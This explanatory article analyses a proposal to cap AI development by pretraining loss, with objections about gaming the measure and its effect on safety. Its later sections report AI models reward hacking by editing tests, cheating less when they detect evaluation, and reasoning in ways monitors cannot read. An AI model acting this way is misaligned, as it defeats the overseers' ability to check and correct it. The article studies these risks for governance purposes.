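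By the same arithmetic, AI assistance is unlikely to explain all of OpenAI's acceleration. If better algorithms alone made loss fall seven times as fast, they would have to improve at least seven times as fast, which would require at least a 49-fold increase in labour. Even the lower end of METR's range, a factor of four, would require a 16-fold increase. Cotra's model is very simple, and OpenAI may have gained more from AI than Anthropic did. Still, catching up probably explains a large part of the break, with AI assistance adding to it.

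The two explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. OpenAI's loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If the company has now caught up and returns to that average, its best released model in November 2027 should have a loss of about 0.72. If the rate since February 2026 continues, that model's loss will be about 0.61, which would be hard to explain as catching up.

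### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic had its own plateau, but no break as sharp as OpenAI's. Only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. These rates come from the figures that 机器之心 transcribed:

| Period | First and last model | Change in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | Claude 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mythos Preview | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
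| April to September 2026 | Mythos Preview, Fable 5.2 | 0.250 to 0.237 | 0.031 |
| April to November 2026 | Mythos Preview, newest internal model | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

Anthropic's loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. Since then it has fallen about one and a half times as fast for released models, and about twice as fast if the internal model is included. METR also sees a speed-up at Anthropic in 2026, but a less clear one than at OpenAI. Techkoll reports that METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat beforehand, while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits the view that OpenAI had more catching up to do.

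The rates are rough because they compare models of different sizes and cover only a few months of 2026. But two companies with different data both improved faster in the same year, so OpenAI's break is less likely to be only a measurement artefact.

Anthropic's improvement also did not depend on enormous training runs. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations of training compute, and many far less. A forecaster who tracked only the size of the largest runs would have missed much of the progress.

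Company decisions can change the dates too. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A trend fitted to past losses could not have predicted that delay.

### Loss and capability sped up at different times

If lower loss drives capability, OpenAI's capability scores should also have started to rise faster in early 2026. METR found no such acceleration in Epoch AI's index or its own METR Capability Index, according to Techkoll.

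Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a research note that had less review than METR's full reports. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens, for example when reasoning at length. Both indices let models use many output tokens, so a model that uses them better can score higher with almost the same loss. OpenAI's models may have improved more through better prediction in some years and more through better use of output tokens in others.

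The timing fits this explanation. Since the speed-up of 2024, OpenAI's index scores have followed a roughly straight line, as nostalgebraist observes. The company's capabilities therefore sped up while its loss was flat, and the capability trend didn't change to match when its loss later began to fall faster. A forecaster who had known every future loss could still have missed the first acceleration and predicted a second one that the indices don't show.

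### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, an earlier attempt to use loss to forecast dates. They reasoned that if a model's writing is indistinguishable from a human expert's over the length of a research paper, the model can probably do the intellectual work of writing one.

The approach uses the gap between a model's loss L and the floor E of the scaling law. This gap is the average evidence, in nats, that each token gives an ideal judge who is trying to tell the model's text from human text. A judge who starts undecided and wants odds of nine to one needs ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, so the number of tokens required is roughly:

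K = 2.2 / (L − E)

An ideal judge needs about 100 tokens when the gap is 0.022. Human judges are much less efficient, so the approach multiplies K by a slowdown factor. If that factor is 100, a person needs 10,000 tokens, about the length of a paper. Reaching a gap of 0.022 takes about 3 × 10^30 operations, based on the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Epoch AI combined estimates like this with projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress to calculate the probability that transformative AI (AI with an economic effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution) would arrive by a given year.

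Those probabilities covered many years, so it is too early to judge the dates. The compute requirement was meant as an upper bound, since a model might do useful research without imitating human writing perfectly. That bound now looks very loose, because AI models have already solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The illustrative 3 × 10^30 operations is more than 30,000 times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for four years, that would account for only a factor of 81 in that gap.

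Predicting when models will reach a given loss has worked less well. A projection that assumes effective compute grows smoothly gives no reason to expect loss at OpenAI to stay flat for almost three years and then fall suddenly. The approach also had no separate term for reinforcement learning, which raised capability while loss was flat.

It also needs a good estimate of the floor. According to KIberblick, Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low the loss can go, and that small improvements near the floor could correspond to large jumps in capability. By the formula above, going from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss to the internal model's lengthens the passage a judge needs by 22% if the floor is 0.60, but by 91% if it is 0.70.

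## What happens when loss becomes a limit on development?

Unlike a forecast, a limit on loss is meant to change how developers train their models, and a company that wants better products will look for ways to improve them without crossing the limit. All the evidence linking loss to capability comes from years when nobody had a reason to do that.

### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki was calling for a slowdown before he published OpenAI's figures. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes his essay of 6 September, which argued that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. His November post proposes something to measure. The argument runs roughly as follows:

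1. Surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression, which perplexity measures.
2. Perplexity can therefore serve as a shared measure of general intelligence, even if AI systems do most of the work of developing new models. Benchmarks for particular skills become obsolete too quickly.
3. Further transformative capabilities are likely at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, and developers may not be testing for them.
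4. As models improve, the main methods of checking their alignment will work less well, and models will more often recognise that someone is testing them.
5. Developers should therefore agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay behind it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

His example of a milestone, in the passage Davidmanheim quotes, is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers would then set the next limit. He also wants them to agree on how to evaluate such models and to look for flaws in each model's safety case, the argument that it is safe enough to use.

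The urgency comes from OpenAI's experience with mathematics. According to KIberblick, Pachocki recalls that soon after the company switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing open problems appeared one after another in one Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up.

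The fourth step has the best support, since OpenAI's own researchers found that models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it down. The first step is weaker because OpenAI's reasoning models became much more capable with almost no change in loss. Even if they only made use of intelligence that was already there, a limit has to account for what they can do with it. The third step relies on thresholds that Pachocki picked out after seeing the results. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that loss and capability will stay linked after developers commit to a limit.

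Pachocki admits several limitations, of which KIberblick lists four: each company measures loss on its own data, loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do, it doesn't capture the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, and nobody knows how low it can go. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, adds that Pachocki doesn't specify the threshold or the milestone, and that it is unclear who would check compliance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the post and hopes that developers will agree on common limits, but Abu-Fadel points out that this doesn't make the proposal company policy.

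### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. The idea, now called Goodhart's law, applies to any measurement that people have a reason to change.

A limit on pretraining loss might slow progress less than one would estimate from Ivanov's figures for open-weight models. The best of those models gained 13.3 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, while models with the same loss gained 6.9, so freezing loss would slow progress by about half if the gain at a fixed loss stayed the same. But developers achieved those 6.9 points while they were also spending money and researchers' time on pretraining. If a limit led them to move both into post-training, and the gain at a fixed loss rose to 10 points a year, the limit would slow progress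 by only a quarter.

Developers could comply with a limit on pretraining loss and still make their models more capable through post-training. A forecaster can correct for past gains from post-training, but nobody has data on how fast it improves when it is the only way left to increase capability.

### Would the limit stop the right models?

Like Pachocki, Kaplan wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. He describes his three objections to loss as drawbacks that a complete system of limits would need to mitigate, so loss could still be one measure among several.

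Loss does not reflect capability gains from reinforcement learning. Suppose developers had agreed in 2024 not to train any model with a loss below 0.89 on OpenAI's code. GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876, would have broken the agreement. The reasoning model o3, with a loss of 0.902, would have complied, although it scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have had the same result. To stop o3 but allow GPT-4o, the limit would have had to fall in the 0.002 gap between their losses, which is too small to enforce.

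Stopping GPT-4.5 may not have been a mistake, though. A limit of 0.89 would also have ruled out GPT-5.5, which has about the same loss and is more capable than o3. A limit on loss makes more sense as a restriction on what developers can later build from a base model than as a judgment of how capable the first product is. But the limit would still have allowed o3, which shows how much a developer could achieve without exceeding it.

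Pachocki would presumably reply that he proposed limits based on perplexity *and other measurements*. That answers the objection only if one of the other measurements covers post-training.

### Making a model look worse

Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but under a limit on loss, a company would want its model to look worse than it is. Kaplan's second objection is that the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. 机器之心 reports that his examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, and letting the format of the test text drift from that of the training text.

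The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model's parameters. Developers normally reduce it towards the end of a run, and the loss drops noticeably as they do. A company could measure the loss before this final phase, report that higher figure, and complete the phase during post-training. At OpenAI's recent pace, reporting a loss 0.03 higher would hide about ten weeks of progress.

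A company could also switch to text diffusion, in which a model produces a whole passage by refining a noisy draft. Such a model isn't trained to predict the next token, so its loss on that task could make it look less capable than it is.

By contrast, Kaplan argues, a company that wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to make its product worse or lie about the result. It would lose customers if it made the product worse, and auditors would have a better chance of detecting a lie.

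People who want a slowdown disagree about how serious this is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that a pretrained model's perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though he agreed that deliberately sabotaging it on a known dataset would be trivial.

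The best answer to Kaplan is that outsiders can check the loss a company reports. An evaluator with access to the base model could measure its loss on text the company has never seen. The evaluator could also continue training briefly with a falling learning rate, and a sudden drop in loss would suggest that the company had measured too early. Finally, the evaluator could compare the reported loss with the company's own forecast for the run. A company that uses loss to plan training will want to know the true value, so it should have internal records to inspect. These checks would not work well for a text diffusion model.

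### More reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection, about safety, is that developers who can't improve pretraining will apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. They might also move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, after the official loss measurement. Measuring the loss again at the end wouldn't reliably catch this, because training a model to be an assistant often makes it worse at predicting ordinary text.

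Kaplan thinks this route is riskier because reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score. Developers train models in environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If an environment checks a program by running tests that the model can edit, training may reinforce editing the tests. Anthropic has thousands of environments, and 机器之心 reports that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In Kaplan's experience, stronger base models also generalise better from alignment training.

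His evidence includes misalignment scores (lower is better) from automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time.

| Model, from the smallest base model to the largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved well partly because it detected that it was being tested.

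An outside experiment somewhat supports that caveat. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat, with or without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. In other respects, such as lying and overclaiming, Fable 5.2 seemed about as bad as Opus 5.5. peralice did the work in a couple of days and describes it as very tentative.

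Without Fable 5.2, the other three scores still improve with size. If size made no difference, four models would rank in this order by chance one time in 24. The more serious weakness is that the comparison doesn't test Kaplan's claim. He worries about a small base model with heavy reinforcement learning, but these scores compare base models of different sizes without isolating the effect of more reinforcement learning. A direct test would take a weaker and a stronger base model, train each with reinforcement learning until both reached the same capability score, and then audit them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), whose co-authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that the debate about why traits become more common during reinforcement learning relies mostly on qualitative arguments. It proposes a way to measure the training pressures responsible.

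Kaplan acknowledges a strong argument against this view. Better pretraining lets models do more reasoning that monitors can't read. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become somewhat less legible, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked. Kaplan answers that the models developers use as monitors will improve too. Better monitors help when they can judge a model by its actions, but they still can't read reasoning that the model never wrote down. He concludes that limiting only pretraining is the greater risk, but the published evidence doesn't settle the question.

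### What developers could do while they wait

Lorica also notes Anthropic's concern that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. If a limit lasted two years and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the first training run afterwards would have nine times the effective compute on the same chips. Stein-Perlman adds that anyone who stole the accumulated methods could use them immediately, without having agreed to any limit.

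Pachocki's plan for successive limits partly addresses this. If the second limit is only slightly below the first, developers can use their accumulated progress only a little at a time. But each step requires evidence that continuing is safe, and Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence of this. Companies eager to proceed could also interpret a milestone such as "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors" in their own favor.

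### One limit for several companies

A common limit also requires companies to measure loss on the same scale. A limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's scale can't be applied to Anthropic's, where even Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313. When Davidmanheim complained that the companies' tokenisers differ, several people at OpenAI replied that they weren't making a specific proposal yet and that adjusting for the difference wasn't hard.

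Measuring loss in bits per byte removes the effect of the tokeniser, but choosing the test text is harder. An outside body would have to collect recent text, keep it secret and score every company's base models on it. A test made up mostly of code would put a company that trains heavily on code closer to the limit than a company whose models are equally capable but trained on more prose. Companies would therefore have an interest in which text is chosen, and some might change their training data in response.

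Each company could instead set a limit in its own units. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, it's fine at first if the figures can't be compared between companies, because the changes within one company's models matter most. That works for tracking progress, but a shared rule would still be hard to write. If every company could lower its loss by 5% before stopping, OpenAI would be allowed a fall of 0.038 from GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic a fall of 0.012 from Fable 5.2. Anthropic's newest internal model has already used up that allowance, while OpenAI's, at 0.732, has not. Nobody knows whether the two allowances correspond to similar gains in capability.

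### Is training compute a better basis?

Governments have mostly based their thresholds on compute. According to Caputo, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. A US executive order set a threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26, according to 机器之心. These thresholds determine which developers or models have extra legal duties. They don't forbid training a larger model, so a badly placed threshold does less damage than a badly placed limit would.

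Compute has advantages over loss as a limit on development. Regulators can track it because it depends on scarce chips and large amounts of electricity, and developers know roughly how much they will use before a run begins. Measuring it also doesn't require choosing a test text or accounting for tokenisers.

But the relationship between compute and capability changes quickly. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer with no internal restrictions on its pace could perhaps stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run. A company that has trained even one model above that threshold can still fall under California's law, but the threshold doesn't identify which of its models are the most capable.

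Since June, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. Redwood Research guessed that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year. If that rate holds, a model that needs 10^26 operations now will need 10^25 in about 18 months, so the lower threshold would soon have the same problem.

A limit on loss avoids this particular weakness because better pretraining algorithms lower the loss and bring the developer closer to the limit. Both measures have trouble with reinforcement learning. A compute threshold can include it if the law counts all training, but Caputo doubts that the AI Act's wording, "cumulative compute used for training", covers the source of reasoning models' abilities unless it is stretched quite far.

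Limiting compute may work better for a whole company than for a single training run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because companies use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the total compute a company uses to make AI more capable. This would slow the research that companies could otherwise accumulate while staying within a limit on loss.

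A limit would also give companies a reason to relabel their work, for example by calling a capability experiment safety research. The simplest protection would be to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition, so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety and give outsiders access to their models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Goodhart's law still applies, but a company can't easily hide a large training run by changing its learning rate.

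### What else could developers measure?

Before Kaplan's post, the blog Don't Worry About the Vase had criticised Anthropic for preferring capability tests without naming a concrete alternative to perplexity. Kaplan now proposes keeping loss as an early warning and tracking other things alongside it.

| Measurement | What it adds to loss | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index after post-training | Gains from reinforcement learning | It is available only once the model exists |
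| Tests of whether a model can evade monitoring | Signs that oversight is failing | The model may recognise the test |
| How much AI speeds up AI research, and how much people still oversee | Risk from models used only inside the company | Outsiders see little of the evidence |

A limit based on a capability index would require every company to use the same version of the index. According to an online summary titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Little data connects the two versions, so their scores aren't directly comparable, although they have been close for a few models. A company subject to the limit would have too much control over the result if it also chose the benchmarks.

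Tests of whether a model can evade monitoring come closest to the milestone that Pachocki wants developers to reach. Evaluation awareness also matters most for these tests, because a model that can recognise an audit can hide the behaviour the audit is meant to detect.

Tracking AI's contribution to research would address the danger that both companies say they want to avoid. It may also be the hardest to do, because the relevant skills are becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues found, and companies keep much of the evidence secret.

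How strict a limit is also depends on how it combines the measurements. A rule that developers must stop if a model's loss is below 0.89 *or* its score on Anthropic's index is above 145 would stop GPT-4.5 and o3 but allow GPT-4o and o1. A weighted average would be less strict, because a company could offset a high capability score by reporting a worse loss.

The "or" rule produces more false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three measurements misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 2.7% of the dangerous models, but at least one wrongly flags about 27% of the safe ones. In practice, the errors won't be independent. A model that deliberately underperforms on a capability test may also behave well in a monitoring test, so the three together would probably miss more than 2.7% of dangerous models.

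Loss is also available earlier than the other measurements. A developer that sees a low loss can prepare more tests before reinforcement learning starts, but when the other results come in, the company may already be using the model internally. According to 机器之心, Kaplan therefore supports Amodei's idea of a waiting period of some days, during which a company wouldn't use a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research and evaluators would have time to test it. This wouldn't depend on anyone choosing the right threshold, but it would only help if a few days were enough to find the problem.

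Someone outside the company also has to check the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They could test unreleased models, which are the ones most likely to speed up AI research. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI towards such evaluations. Embedded evaluators could also check the loss measurements, since they could see the base model, the company's forecasts and when in training the company measured the loss. Whether they could make a company stop depends on powers that neither Pachocki's proposal nor Kaplan's reply specifies.
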